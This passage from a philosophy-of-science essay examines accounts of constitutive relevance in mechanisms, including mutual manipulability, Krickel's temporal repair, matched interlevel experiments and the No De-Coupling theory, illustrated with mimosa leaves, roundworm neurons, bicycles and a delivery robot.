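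The middle rows are awkward for the weaker reading because they contain the cases Craver used to show what the criterion could do. Craver and colleagues are probably right about the criterion's wording, and Baumgartner and Casini about how Craver used it. Craver wrote that a good explanation describes all and only the relevant components, and Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, also describes the aim as picking out "all and only" those. Checking that an explanation includes only relevant components requires a way to show that something is not a component.

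Drawing a boundary requires the stronger reading for the same reason. The weaker reading gives only a sufficient condition for being part of a mechanism. An inquiry that relied on it could establish that the robot's planner was part of the crossing mechanism, but it could not exclude the logger, which records every crossing but affects none.

The stronger reading also has a problem case. Craver and colleagues count both kidneys as components, but one kidney can do the work of two, so each seems to fail the bottom-up test, as blood flow does. If kidneys and blood flow give the same pattern of results, no rule based on that pattern can include one and exclude the other.

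One way out is to stop the second kidney from compensating, so that removing the first would make a difference. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) take it to be a standard assumption of MM that further interventions cancel out compensation of this kind. This lets MM count the kidneys as relevant, but it makes it harder to show that something is irrelevant. Before declaring blood flow sterile, a researcher would have to be sure that nothing else had made up for the missing blood. Blocking compensation is also hard to reconcile with the requirement to test in the conditions relevant to the explanation, because a kidney that cannot adjust isn't in its normal condition.

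Baumgartner and Gebharter also point out that one successful intervention shows that a part can change the whole, but showing that it can't requires establishing that no suitable intervention is possible. Failed attempts are only inductive evidence of that.

### Why an ideal intervention on the whole is impossible

The main objection to MM concerns the top-down condition. Baumgartner and Gebharter give the most careful version, which rests on the following premises.

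1. **Supervenience.** The whole cannot change unless at least one of its components changes.
2. **No causation between levels.** A whole and its components do not cause one another.
3. **Surgical intervention.** An ideal intervention on one variable with respect to another can reach the second only by way of the first.
4. **The top-down condition.** If a part is a component, some ideal intervention on the whole changes that part.

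Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate the argument with *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside them drops, their tissue collapses and the leaf folds. Touching the plant looks like a good top-down experiment, because one triggers the folding and finds that the cells release potassium.

By the first premise, whatever makes a difference to the folding makes a difference to at least one of its components. Suppose the touch changes the release of potassium. On Woodward's theory of causation, the touch then causes both the folding and the release, because it makes a difference to both. This could happen in three ways. The touch might cause the folding, which causes the release. It might cause the release, which causes the folding. Or it might cause each by a separate path.

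The second premise rules out the first two arrangements, since the release is part of the folding. That leaves the separate paths, which the third premise rules out because the touch would reach the potassium without going through the folding. So the touch is not an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium. The argument is not specific to touch or to plants.

If an experimenter changes the folding through the cell pressure and leaves the potassium alone, the result is no evidence that the potassium matters, even though the change could count as an ideal intervention with respect to the potassium.

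The force of this objection depends on whether MM gives a necessary or only a sufficient condition for being a component. If passing both tests is necessary, and nothing can pass the top-down one, then no mechanism has any components. If passing both is only sufficient, MM is true but never applies to anything. Craver and colleagues prefer this weaker reading, which avoids the absurd result but leaves MM unusable.

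Craver and colleagues accept much of this. They also show that the problem can be stated without supervenience, whose exact nature philosophers dispute. It is enough that the part overlaps with the whole, since a cause must be distinct from its effect. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, also grants that the requirements on interventions make mutual manipulation impossible, then examines two proposals for replacing it.

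### Fat-handedness

An intervention is *fat-handed* if it changes things besides its target that may affect the result. A surgeon with thick fingers who tries to press one nerve but also presses its neighbour can't tell which one made the patient's leg twitch.

With better instruments the surgeon could press on one nerve alone, but no instrument would let an experimenter change a leaf's folding without changing anything the folding consists of. Craver and colleagues call this fat-handedness metaphysically necessary, not an accident of technique. They think the word "fat-handed" obscures the issue, since people usually worry about fat-handedness because the two variables are independent, competing candidates for the cause, and a whole and its part don't compete in that way.

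In the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Gualtiero Piccinini suspected that the critics were mistaken, because scientists perform these manipulations constantly. He argued that Craver had defined his own notion of an ideal intervention, so an objection based on Woodward's was irrelevant. He added that pushing a cart full of groceries also moves the groceries, and that it would be odd to say the push took one path to the cart and another to the groceries.

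Appealing to Craver's own definition doesn't help much. Beate Krickel replied in the comments that this definition still forbids an intervention that changes both variables directly. Baumgartner and Gebharter cite a proof by Leuridan that every intervention in Craver's sense is also an intervention in Woodward's.

The groceries raise a better question, which is whether the push affects the cart and its contents by one path or two. Krickel answered that Woodward's theory concerns paths between variables, and "the cart" and "the groceries" are different variables, however many pushes there were. Woodward denies that the push is a common cause, because one should be able to fix the effects of a common cause independently of each other. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the label is unimportant and offer "two-path cause" instead. I doubt that much depends on how we count the paths. Either the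 theory of interventions treats the cart and its contents as two variables, in which case the push is not surgical, or it makes an exception for parts and wholes, which someone has to specify.

### Accepting causation between wholes and parts

Felipe Romero's *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's criterion, and the arguments that wholes and parts do not cause one another. Romero rejects causation between levels and reinterprets the experiments as fat-handed interventions. In 2019, Prychitko, in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, still found no account that respected all three of Craver's commitments, namely that experiments across levels establish relevance, that these experiments are interventions, and that no causation runs between a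 mechanism and its components.

Leuridan (2012) rejected the ban on causation between a mechanism and its parts. He argued that if Woodward is right that manipulability is the mark of causation, then mutual manipulability is mutual causation, and constitutive relevance is a kind of causal relevance that runs in both directions. The proof that the experiments are impossible then fails, because the touch can affect the potassium through the folding.

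This view requires a strange kind of causation, in which the folding and the release of potassium cause each other while both are happening, with no delay between them. Ordinary feedback loops are harmless because they take time, as when a room's warmth switches off the heating and the room later cools. If the loops were instantaneous, a thing would help to cause its own cause. Baumgartner and Gebharter find this coherent but unlike any other causal structure we know, and most mechanists have not followed Leuridan.

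Schindler also objects to both Leuridan and Craver that if the relation between mechanisms and phenomena is symmetrical, it is hard to say why mechanisms explain phenomena but not the reverse. For example, the release of potassium explains why the leaf folds, but the folding doesn't explain the release. When Schindler raised this with Craver by email in 2012, Craver was prepared to accept that phenomena might explain mechanisms too.

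Craver did not need to concede so much. His criterion includes parthood, and nothing is a proper part of its own part, so the three conditions together are not symmetrical even though the two experimental ones are. Schindler objects that this reply contradicts Craver's statement that all constitutive dependency runs in both directions. It does, but Craver could give up that statement more easily than the asymmetry of explanation. Schindler also allows that there would be no problem if MM were only a method of finding components, since experiments in both directions can identify a component while leaving open which way the dependence runs. Craver and colleagues now say that MM was always a method, though Schindler cites several passages from the book that suggest otherwise.

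### Woodward's relaxed interventions

Another response is to change the definition of an ideal intervention. Woodward later did this when addressing whether mental states can cause anything if they depend on brain states. His original definition required every path from the intervention to the effect variable to go through the variable being manipulated. The relaxed definition also allows paths through variables on which the manipulated variable supervenes, so an intervention on the whole can change its parts and still count as ideal.

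Touching the *Mimosa* now counts as an intervention on the folding. The touch affects the potassium without going through the folding, but the new clause allows this because the potassium belongs to the folding's supervenience base. The experiments that both halves of MM require are therefore possible again.

Unfortunately, Woodward relaxed his definition of causation to match, so that X causes Y if some relaxed intervention on X changes Y while everything else except the supervenience bases stays fixed. The touch meets this condition for the folding and the potassium, so the folding causes the release. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that this contradicts the view that there is no causation between levels. They would repair the definition by adding time, so that X causes Y only if a change in X at one moment makes a difference to Y at a strictly later one. Since a whole changes together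 with its parts, the relation between them would no longer count as causal.

Even if that works, the experiments are no longer evidence that something is a component. We can explain why touching the plant changes both the folding and the potassium without mentioning components, by saying that the touch causes both. The same explanation would fit two otherwise unrelated effects. Krickel raised a related problem in the discussion under Piccinini's post. To know that an intervention is ideal in the relaxed sense, we have to know that the whole supervenes on the other variable it affects. For example, a mental task changes both the thinking and the blood flow in the brain. To know that the exception applies, we would already have to know that blood flow is part of what the thinking consists of, which is what the experiment was supposed to establish.

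Baumgartner and Gebharter use the obstacle itself as a criterion. Some intervention can usually change one of two unrelated effects of a common cause without changing the other, but no intervention can change a phenomenon without changing at least one of its components. If every intervention anyone tries on the phenomenon also changes one of its proposed components, the best explanation is that those components make it up.

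In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel (2018) raises several objections to requiring that every intervention on a phenomenon affect some member of a set of candidate components. Hitting a moving car with an enormous hammer can both stop it and smash the windscreen, yet the windscreen does not help the car to move. The requirement doesn't tell us whether the windscreen is an idle member of the set. And since it concerns every possible intervention, no number of experiments completes the test. Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling theory (2017) builds on the same idea but adds a condition against idle members and accepts that the verdicts are inductive.

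### Acting on earlier and later phases

Krickel's own repair starts from the fact that a phenomenon such as navigating a maze takes time. The mouse enters the pool, swims one way, turns, and finds the platform. These phases are parts of the navigation in time, as the hippocampus is a part of the mouse in space. The whole navigation can't cause hippocampal activity, because the two overlap. But an early phase can cause that activity, which can then cause a later phase, because the three occur at different times.

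On her account, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if and only if

1. X's φ-ing is a spatial part of S's ψ-ing, which means that X lies within S and acts while S is ψ-ing;
2. some phase of S's ψ-ing is a cause of X's φ-ing; and
3. some phase of S's ψ-ing is an effect of X's φ-ing.

Suppose a mouse enters the pool at time 1 and finds the platform at time 4. The activity in its hippocampus at time 3 counts as relevant under mutual manipulability for two reasons. If the experimenter had put the mouse in at a different spot, different cells would have been active at time 3. If the experimenter had altered the activity at time 3, the mouse would probably have found the platform later, or not at all. The mouse's stomach was also active at time 3, but it doesn't count as relevant, because moving the starting point would not have changed the stomach's activity, and changing that activity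 would not have delayed the mouse.

Krickel's definition applies to single episodes. A mouse with a weak stomach might growl whenever it swam fast, and swim differently because of the growling. The stomach would then be relevant to that mouse's swimming, though not to how mice swim in general. Nobody can intervene on an episode that is over, so scientists have to compare episodes that differ in only one respect, and repeat the comparison with many mice to reach general conclusions.

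This avoids the impossibility proof, and I think it also avoids the circularity in Woodward's relaxed notion. Putting the mouse in at a different spot alters whatever makes up its entry into the pool, including some activity in the hippocampus at time 1, so Krickel needs the relaxed notion to allow those changes. But the activity under test occurs at time 3, so it isn't part of what makes up the entry, and she does not have to assume the answer.

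Krickel's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so they can exclude things. Blood flow fails the third condition if it has no effect on any later phase of the task, and a steady heartbeat fails the second. The conditions also seem to give the right result for the kidneys. Krickel relies on Woodward's account of causation between particular events, which requires holding other causes at their actual values. If the second kidney keeps working at its actual rate, losing the first does change the blood.

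The account has trouble with the start and end of a phenomenon. A component that acts at the very start has no earlier phase to cause its activity, and one that acts at the very end has no later phase to affect. Krickel answers by dividing the first or last phase into smaller ones until some part of it comes before or after the component's activity. This shrinks the problem but doesn't remove it, because no part of the phenomenon comes before its first instant or after its last. She has also conceded, in a comment on Piccinini's post, that requiring different times may not suit every case. Changes in a car's engine come before changes in its motion, but its wheels turn at the same time as it moves.

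The first condition is the most troublesome for the robot, because it brings back the question of whether S includes the operator, and Krickel's account gives no way to answer that question. The account would still let an investigator sort the things inside the robot.

Baumgartner and Casini suspect that Krickel's account does not make constitution distinctly non-causal. Krickel insists that it does, since the component is part of the phenomenon and only the phenomenon's phases are the component's causes and effects. But all the experiments in her account test ordinary causation, from earlier to later. The hippocampus counts as a component, and not just a link in a causal chain, because it lies inside the mouse.

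Craver had come close to this view in 2007, when he wrote that in top-down experiments one intervenes on S's ψ-ing by providing the conditions under which S regularly ψs. One makes a worm retreat by tapping its head, and an engineer would make the robot cross by bringing it to a kerb when there is a gap in the traffic. Both interventions supply the input to the behaviour rather than acting on the behaviour as a whole. The matched interlevel experiments of 2021 start from that description and no longer require the component to lie inside anything.

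## Causal betweenness and matched experiments

Squeezing a bicycle's brake lever pulls a cable, which presses two pads against the rim of the wheel. A mechanic can test whether the cable belongs to the braking mechanism by squeezing the lever and watching the cable, then pulling the cable by hand and watching the pads. Neither experiment requires intervening on the braking as a whole. Harinen used this example in arguing for "causal inbetweenness", the view that mutual manipulability is best understood as a relation among three variables: the phenomenon's input, the part's activity and the phenomenon's output. A top-down experiment changes the input and measures the part, while a bottom-up experiment changes the part and measures the output.

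He still placed the lever and the pads on a higher level than the cable, so he had to accept that some causation runs between levels. Craver and colleagues kept his three variables but avoided this consequence, because the input and output only mark the ends of the process and so are neither above nor below its steps. Only the process as a whole is on a higher level, and an experimenter acts on it by supplying its input.

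Constitutive relevance is then *causal betweenness*. A part's activity is a component if the input contributes to producing that activity, which in turn contributes to producing the output. Craver and colleagues distinguish this claim about what makes something a component from any claim about how to identify components.

In 1956 Hans Reichenbach used probabilities to define when one event lies causally between two others. On his definition, B lies between A and C if B makes C more likely than A does (P(C|B) > P(C|A)) and if, once B has happened, A makes no further difference to how likely C is (P(C|A and B) = P(C|B)). Wesley Salmon objected in 1980 that a kicked ball can bounce off the referee's head into the goal. Hitting the referee plausibly makes a goal less likely, yet it comes between the kick and the goal. Salmon concluded that betweenness requires a continuous causal process, and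 Craver and colleagues agree. They admit that nobody has fully explained what it is for one event to produce another, especially when a mechanism works by preventing something.

### The four conditions and the worm's touch neuron

Craver and colleagues call their new test the matched interlevel experiments criterion, or MIE. It consists of three experiments and a condition linking them, which together suffice to show that something is a component. Their example is ALML, a neuron that senses touch on a roundworm's head. The input is a tap on the head and the output is the worm's backward movement.

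1. Inhibition: an experimenter supplies the input while preventing the part from acting, and the output changes or fails to occur. If someone disables ALML and taps the worm's head, the worm doesn't back up as it normally would.
2. Stimulation: an experimenter makes the part act directly, and the output occurs. If someone feeds current into ALML, the worm backs up although nobody has touched it.
3. Activation: an experimenter supplies the input, and the part's activity occurs along with the output. If someone taps the head and records from ALML, the neuron fires and the worm backs up.
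4. Matching: the activity that the experimenter prevents or brings about in the first two experiments is of the same kind as the activity recorded in the third, and the values overlap.

Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim. Inhibition shows that ALML is needed for the tap to have its normal effect, stimulation shows that ALML can cause the movement, and activation shows that the tap makes ALML fire when the worm does back up. In an activation experiment, the experimenter delivers the tap and so learns that it drives the firing. People often dismiss these experiments as merely correlational because they show only that the neuron fires while the worm moves, which Craver and colleagues call a half-truth.

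This also answers Baumgartner and Gebharter's proof that top-down interventions are impossible. Craver and colleagues add a fourth arrangement to the three that Baumgartner and Gebharter ruled out. In it, the intervention causes the input, the input leads through a series of steps to the part's activity, and that activity leads through further steps to the output. No intervention therefore acts on the whole to change the part, or on the part to change the whole.

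None of the conditions requires ALML to be inside the worm, because Craver and colleagues dropped the parthood condition. An engineer could therefore run all three experiments on the remote operator by blocking his console, sending the "go" signal for him, and checking whether the robot's message leads him to press the button.

### Why the activities have to match

Suppose a tap makes a worm's neuron fire in rhythmic bursts. An experimenter then drives the same neuron with a steady train of 80 impulses a second, and the worm turns. Both reports may describe the neuron as "activated", but its firing pattern was different in each case. The experiments haven't shown that the bursting caused by the tap affects the worm's movement.

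The other example concerns quantities. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and making ALML fire extremely fast can kill it, an effect called excitotoxicity. But brushing with a hair can't kill the neuron, because the firing rates it produces are far below the lethal ones. Someone who combined the two findings without comparing the rates would wrongly conclude that the firing rate links the brushing to the neuron's death.

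This shows why two true causal claims don't always combine into a third, but it doesn't quite show that MIE needs its fourth condition, matching. Brushing never kills the neuron, so preventing the neuron from firing during a brushing would not save it, and the case already fails the inhibition experiment. The delivery robot can provide a case that passes all three experiments and fails only on matching. Suppose the robot's processor warms from 60 to 62 degrees whenever the robot reaches a kerb and works out whether to cross. If an engineer chills the processor to minus 40, it stops working and the robot stays put. If she heats it to 110, it malfunctions and the robot lurches across the road. The processor's temperature thus passes inhibition, stimulation and activation. But the normal two-degree warming has no effect on whether the robot crosses, and only the matching condition excludes it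 from the mechanism.

Craver and colleagues concede that the condition is vague. They have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind, or of how much their ranges must overlap. This is often less of a problem in engineered systems than in worms, because a designer can list the values that a signal takes in normal use.

### Two kinds of component the test misses

Satisfying MIE is sufficient but not necessary for being a component, and Craver and colleagues describe two kinds of component that can fail it. One is a redundant part, such as either of a person's kidneys. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other compensates, so the inhibition experiment shows no change unless the body is under strain. Yet both kidneys were contributing to the result before the operation.

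The other is a *standing condition*, something the process needs in order to run but which the input does not change. The example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle joining the two pedal arms. The input is pushing on the pedals and the output is forward motion. The spindle passes the tests easily, since turning it directly drives the bike. Removing the bracket or bending it out of shape stops pedalling from moving the bike, so the bracket passes the inhibition test. But no change to the bracket's shape will drive the bike along a flat road, and pedalling doesn't alter its shape, so it fails the other two.

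Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as a component, because it takes part in the turning of the spindle inside it, which is an event between the pedalling and the motion. They think every mechanism depends on such stable structures. A worm's neurotransmitter has a chemical structure that no nerve signal alters, and ALML exists whether or not anyone touches the worm.

Baumgartner and Casini notice that this reverses Craver's 2007 verdict on the heartbeat in word completion, even though the heartbeat and the bracket give the same pattern of results. If the bracket is a component of cycling, it is hard to see why the heart is not a component of completing words.

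### A test that can include but never exclude

Baumgartner and Casini published the most thorough criticism of MIE in 2025. Craver, Glennan and Povich do not appear to have published a reply by late 2026, so a defence has to draw mostly on their 2021 paper.

One complaint is that MIE gives up the purpose of Craver's original test, which was to separate components from everything else. Even the weaker reading of that test excluded parts that failed in both directions, but MIE has no such clause. Failing one or all of its conditions does not show that something is irrelevant, because it might still be a component, like the kidney or the bracket. Increased blood flow in a working brain fails inhibition and stimulation, but MIE cannot rule it out. The same is true of the robot's logger.

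The complaint is correct about MIE, but it is less damaging to causal betweenness. If components are whatever lies causally between input and output, then anything that doesn't lie there is not a component, whether or not an experiment can show it. Craver and colleagues also mention other kinds of evidence, some of which can rule things out as components. Two unconnected neurons cannot signal to each other directly. Likewise, an engineer can read the robot's software to check whether any module uses the log during a crossing. If none does, and the logger has no other way to affect the robot's movement, the logger isn't on the path.

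Background knowledge often lets us exclude things from a mechanism without any experiment. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa notes that we don't need paired experiments to know that fuzzy dice hanging in a car play no part in driving it. Scientists also often infer a mechanism because it would best explain what they have measured. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley fixed the voltage across the membrane of an axon, a nerve cell's long fibre, and measured the current with sodium in the surrounding fluid, then without it, then with it again. The early current flowed inward, then outward, then inward. They inferred that the membrane was letting sodium ions through, although they couldn't manipulate or measure the flow of ions directly. Aizawa takes such cases to show that accounts based on paired experiments overlook an important part of scientific practice. The cases don't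 count against MIE as a sufficient test, but they do suggest that we could use other kinds of evidence to exclude things.

### Paths and processes

The other main complaint is that "causally between" is ambiguous. Baumgartner and Casini find support in the 2021 paper for three readings and argue that none fits MIE.

On the *path* reading, a component is a variable on a causal path from input to output. There is such a path if some change in the input makes a difference to the part, and some change in the part makes a difference to the output. MIE is sufficient to establish this, but not necessary. Activation shows that the input affects the part, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that the part affects the output, so one of those two is redundant. Matching is also unnecessary, since the change that the input makes to the part need not be the change that affects the output. On this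 reading, the firing rate lies on a path from the brushing to the neuron's death, although no brushing could kill the neuron. Since Craver and colleagues introduced matching to block that conclusion, they probably don't think that being on a path is enough to be a component.

On the *process* reading, there must be some setting in which one value of the part is both an effect of the input and a cause of the output. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the difference with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Testosterone below a certain threshold causes hair growth, so there is a path from the drug to the hair. If the drug cannot lower testosterone that far, it never influences hair growth along that path. The process reading makes sense of the matching condition and fits the references to continuous processes in the 2021 paper. Baumgartner and Casini then describe a structure that meets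 all four conditions even though the input never influences the output through the part.

The structure has an input, an output and two intermediate variables, Φ and Ω, each of which can be on or off. A further variable, Δ, represents the background and has three possible values. The whole system follows three rules:

- Ω is on if and only if the input is on.
- Φ is on if and only if the background is δ₁, or the background is δ₃ and the input is on.
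- The output is on if and only if the background is δ₁ and both Ω and Φ are on, or the background is δ₂ and Φ is on, or the background is δ₃ and Ω is on.

For the delivery robot, Φ can be a lamp, Ω the planner's proposal to cross, the input arrival at the kerb, and the output crossing. At night (δ₁) the lamp is always on, and the robot crosses only if the planner proposes it and the lamp is lit. In the workshop (δ₂) the lamp is off unless a technician switches it on as a start signal, and the robot drives across a test road whenever the lamp lights up. By day (δ₃) the lamp comes on at every kerb as a courtesy to pedestrians, and whether the robot crosses depends only on the planner.

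| Background | What turns the lamp on | What makes the robot cross | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night (δ₁) | It is always on | Planner's proposal and lamp together | Inhibition: the robot arrives, a technician turns off the lamp, and the robot stays |
| Workshop (δ₂) | Only a technician | Lamp | Stimulation: a technician turns on the lamp, and the robot crosses |
| Day (δ₃) | Arrival at the kerb | Planner's proposal | Activation: the robot arrives, the lamp comes on, and the robot crosses |

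The values match as well, since the lamp is either on or off throughout. According to MIE, the lamp is therefore a component of the process that leads from arrival to crossing. But arrival affects the lamp only by day, when the lamp has no effect on crossing. The lamp affects crossing only at night and in the workshop, when arrival has no effect on the lamp. Arrival therefore never leads to a crossing by way of the lamp. The lamp is a standing condition at night and a sterile effect by day, and MIE counts it as a component by combining experiments done under these different conditions.

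A standard test from Woodward's work on causation gives the right answer. To test whether the input influences the output through the lamp, an experimenter blocks the other route by fixing the planner's proposal, keeps the background stable, and changes the input. The output doesn't respond in any of the three backgrounds. If she fixes the lamp instead and leaves the planner free, the output does respond by day, so only the planner is on an active route. On the process reading, Baumgartner and Casini add, this test can exclude things as well as include them under ideal conditions. The test also works for the kidneys, because the experimenter can hold the second kidney at its normal rate while testing the first.

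A defender can reply that nobody should combine experiments from three different backgrounds. Craver's 2007 conditions applied "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", a phrase missing from MIE. The counterexample fails if we restore that phrase and require all the experiments to share one background. At night the lamp fails the stimulation condition, since lighting it does nothing unless the planner also proposes to cross. In the workshop and by day it fails the inhibition condition.

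The repair is a good one, but it has two drawbacks. First, it makes the stimulation experiment optional, because once the background is fixed, inhibition and activation are enough when the values match. If ALML is quiet without a tap and fires with one, and returning it to its quiet state during a tap stops the worm from backing up, then the tap was working through ALML. Second, it makes the test more demanding than much laboratory practice. In the memory research that Craver used as his model, the scientists who recorded from the hippocampus during navigation worked with rats, and those who disabled or boosted its receptors worked with mice. Combining such results means assuming that the animals don't differ in the way the robot's day and night do. That assumption is often reasonable, but the experiments don't establish it. An engineer with one robot and a simulator can keep the background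 fixed far more easily.

A different reply is that betweenness holds among particular events, as Craver and colleagues stress. On any particular occasion the lamp doesn't lie between arrival and crossing, so their theory of what components are correctly excludes it, and only the test goes wrong. Baumgartner and Casini think that Craver and colleagues cannot mean particular events, because interventions apply only to repeatable types. This seems too strong, since Woodward also gave an account of causation between particular events, and Krickel relies on it. Still, accepting this reply means accepting that something can pass the test without being a component, which Craver and colleagues had denied.

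### Gravity, weather and the bicycle

Neither of these readings can include the bottom bracket, because pedalling makes no difference to it. Baumgartner and Casini compare the bracket to oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match starts a fire only if oxygen is present, so oxygen influences the fire and affects how much the match matters. But the match doesn't cause the oxygen to be there, so oxygen is a separate cause of the fire and isn't causally between the match and the fire.

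Craver and colleagues insist that the bracket is a component, so they may have in mind a *modulation* reading, on which a component either lies on the path or alters how the path works. Baumgartner and Casini reply that something the input doesn't affect cannot be *causally* between input and output, whatever its position in space and time. If the bracket underlies the process in some other way, as a legal principle lies behind a court's ruling, the relation is not causal.

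Craver and colleagues could amend their theory to cover both cases by counting anything on the path, or any standing condition of it, as a component. This would add many components. Cycling depends on gravity, moderate temperatures, oxygen, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces that hold the bike together. Rain, wind and road friction also affect how pedalling turns into motion. Limiting standing conditions to events during the ride would not help, since it is windy during the ride too. The obvious way to keep the bracket and exclude the wind is to require that standing conditions be parts of the bicycle, but this brings back the acting system S, which Craver and colleagues had removed because it caused the earlier trouble.

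Craver and colleagues anticipated some of this when they wrote that there may be "more than one way to lie causally between" inputs and outputs, but they didn't say what the other ways are. The simplest reply would be to withdraw the claim about the bracket and treat standing conditions as background, as Craver did with the heartbeat in 2007. The neuron would still be a component because it fires, even though its existence doesn't depend on the tap. The account would lose little except the intuition that the bracket is part of how a bicycle works.

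Another reply, which nobody seems to have made, would keep that intuition by pointing out that pedalling changes the load on the bracket, though not its shape. When the rider pushes down, the spindle presses on its bearings and the bracket pushes back. Without that resistance, the spindle would shift out of place instead of turning. The bracket's pushing varies with the pedalling and contributes to the motion, so it lies on the path in the ordinary sense. Gravity and air temperature are excluded because pedalling doesn't change them, but the road is included because it pushes back on the tyre in the same way. Including the road is odd if the question is what belongs to the bicycle, but reasonable if the question is how pushing on pedals turns into forward motion.

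On this reply, whether something is a standing condition depends on which of its features we consider. The threshold in the robot's planner is a harder case than the bracket, because nothing that happens at the kerb changes the stored number or puts a load on it. Written procedures raise the same problem.

### Whether anything is left besides causation

Baumgartner and Casini also object that MIE removes the difference Craver wanted between constitutive relevance and causation. In the 2007 test, the part and the phenomenon depended on each other. Under MIE, the part depends on the input, the output depends on the part, and no experiment changes the phenomenon. The worm's phenomenon is the dependence of its movement on the tap. Tapping the worm's head sets the input but leaves that dependence unchanged. Changing the dependence would mean, for example, rewiring the worm's brain. Finding components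 has become the ordinary task of finding the causes that link an input to an output, and researchers already have methods for that.

As Baumgartner and Casini note, Weinberger raised a similar objection to Harinen's account in 2019. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, we can call the whole chain C. Y is then a part of C, and neither causes the other, but naming the chain hasn't added anything to the explanation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, reaches the same conclusion from experiments on nerve impulses. She argues that results which satisfy MIE establish only that one thing mediates between two others, and that scientists don't need to interpret them as showing constitution. She still thinks mechanists' explanations are powerful, because mechanists are good at investigating complicated causal structures on several scales.

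The objection is persuasive, and it weakens a contrast the robot case seemed to offer. The manager who set the threshold looked like a cause of the crossing, and the operator who pressed "go" looked like a component. If components are intermediate causes, both people are causes of the crossing, and the only difference in how they relate to it is that the manager acted before the point we chose as the input and the operator after it. The distinction may still be useful, just as it is useful to distinguish what happened during a flight from what happened before take-off.

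Kistler thinks the problem goes further and that causal betweenness leaves no mechanisms at all. If ALML's firing is a step in the worm's retreat, it is also a process with its own input and output, so on this account it is a chain of smaller events, such as the opening of ion channels. Those events are in turn chains of still smaller ones. Replacing every step with its chain eventually leaves a single sequence at the most basic level, with "the neuron fires" and "the worm backs up" as labels for stretches of it. Kistler objects that biologists manipulate and observe whole worms as well as their smallest parts, that there may be no most basic level, and that causation may have no place in fundamental physics.

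This goes too far. If the firing is the same thing as a chain of channels opening, the firing happens whenever the chain does, as a journey happens when its stages do. Aizawa adds that Craver and colleagues explicitly describe a level of inputs and outputs and a level of components. He agrees with Kistler, though, that Craver and colleagues' account doesn't match how scientists study systems like the worm. Kistler also claims that the account handles only simple chains, but Craver and colleagues compare a process to a rope of entwined fibres and allow its paths to branch and rejoin.

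Kistler keeps the three experiments and adds three requirements. Each intervention and measurement must suit the level of its target. For example, a researcher touches the head of a one-millimetre worm with an instrument of about that size, but records from a neuron with an electrode. The input, the part's activity and the output must occur one after another, and the part must lie spatially within the system S. Experiments then reveal only causal relations, and a researcher infers constitution from those relations together with facts about where and when things happen. This gives constitution content beyond causal relations, which it seems to lack in Craver and colleagues' version, and it excludes gravity and the wind from the mechanism of cycling. In the delivery robot case, it also excludes the operator in his distant office unless someone has already counted him as part of S, and the three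 experiments cannot show whether counting him was right.

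## Constitution as unbreakable coupling and as regularity

If components are only intermediate causes, constitution is just a name for a stretch of the causal chain. Baumgartner and Casini defend a different view in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017). It starts from the impossibility of changing the folding of a mimosa's leaf without changing something the folding consists of. This kind of impossibility defeated mutual manipulability, but Baumgartner and Gebharter had already turned it into a criterion, which Baumgartner and Casini build into a full definition of constitution, the No De-Coupling theory (NDC).

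### The four conditions

The coupling holds in only one direction. Every cause of the folding also changes some component, but a component can change slightly without changing the whole. For example, the cells might release slightly more potassium while the leaf folds exactly as before.

In the formal statement, a part's activity Φ₁ is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon Ψ if and only if there is a set of variables V that contains Ψ and a smaller set Φ = {Φ₁, …, Φₙ}, such that:

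1. **Parthood.** Whatever the members of Φ do together happens inside the region of space and time that Ψ occupies.
2. **Coupling.** Every cause of Ψ in V also changes at least one member of Φ.
3. **Minimality.** No member of Φ is surplus. If we took any one of them out, some cause of Ψ would change none of the rest.
4. **No de-coupling.** The coupling survives whatever further causes of Ψ we add to V.

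Baumgartner and Casini illustrate minimality with a cruising car. Starting the engine starts both the car and its air conditioning, and an accident can both stop the car and warp its ashtray. The air conditioning and the ashtray therefore share causes with the car's cruising. But the accident also changes the engine, so a set of parts without the ashtray still includes one that the accident affects.

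The fourth condition rules out couplings that appear only because V contains too few causes. Suppose the only cause of the cruise in V is the ignition key. The air conditioning by itself is then coupled to the cruise, because turning the key starts and stops both. Adding the brake pedal to V breaks the coupling, since braking stops the car while the air conditioning keeps running.

### Kidneys, brackets and chains

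Both kidneys pass the test. If someone has lost the right kidney, damage to the left one changes the concentration of the blood without affecting the right one, so a set that covers every cause must include the left kidney or something in it. The same argument applies to the right kidney when the left one is lost. Baumgartner and Casini add that the two kidneys need not belong to the same minimal set, since belonging to any minimal set is enough.

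The bicycle's bottom bracket does not count as a constituent of the bike's movement. Baumgartner and Casini reason that the two share no common causes, since pedalling leaves the bracket unchanged. But a hammer blow to the bracket can also stop the bike, so the two can share a cause. Minimality is a safer reason to exclude the bracket. The blow stops the bike by jamming the spindle, so a set of constituents that includes the spindle already accounts for the blow's effect, and the bracket is redundant.

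This reasoning could also exclude a car's engine, which Baumgartner and Casini count as a component. Cutting the engine stops the car by way of the wheels. If the turning of the wheels changes whenever the car's motion does, the wheels alone are coupled to the motion, and the engine looks as surplus as the bracket. For the engine to belong to a set alongside the wheels, some cause must change the cruise and the engine while the wheels turn as before. Towing a car with a dead engine does this if "cruising" means moving under the car's own power, but not if it just means moving. Another set might include the engine and leave out the wheels, but it would still have to cover everything that can stop the wheels. When a phenomenon consists of a chain of steps, whether an early step counts as a component under NDC can therefore depend on how someone described the phenomenon.

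### Why the evidence is never conclusive

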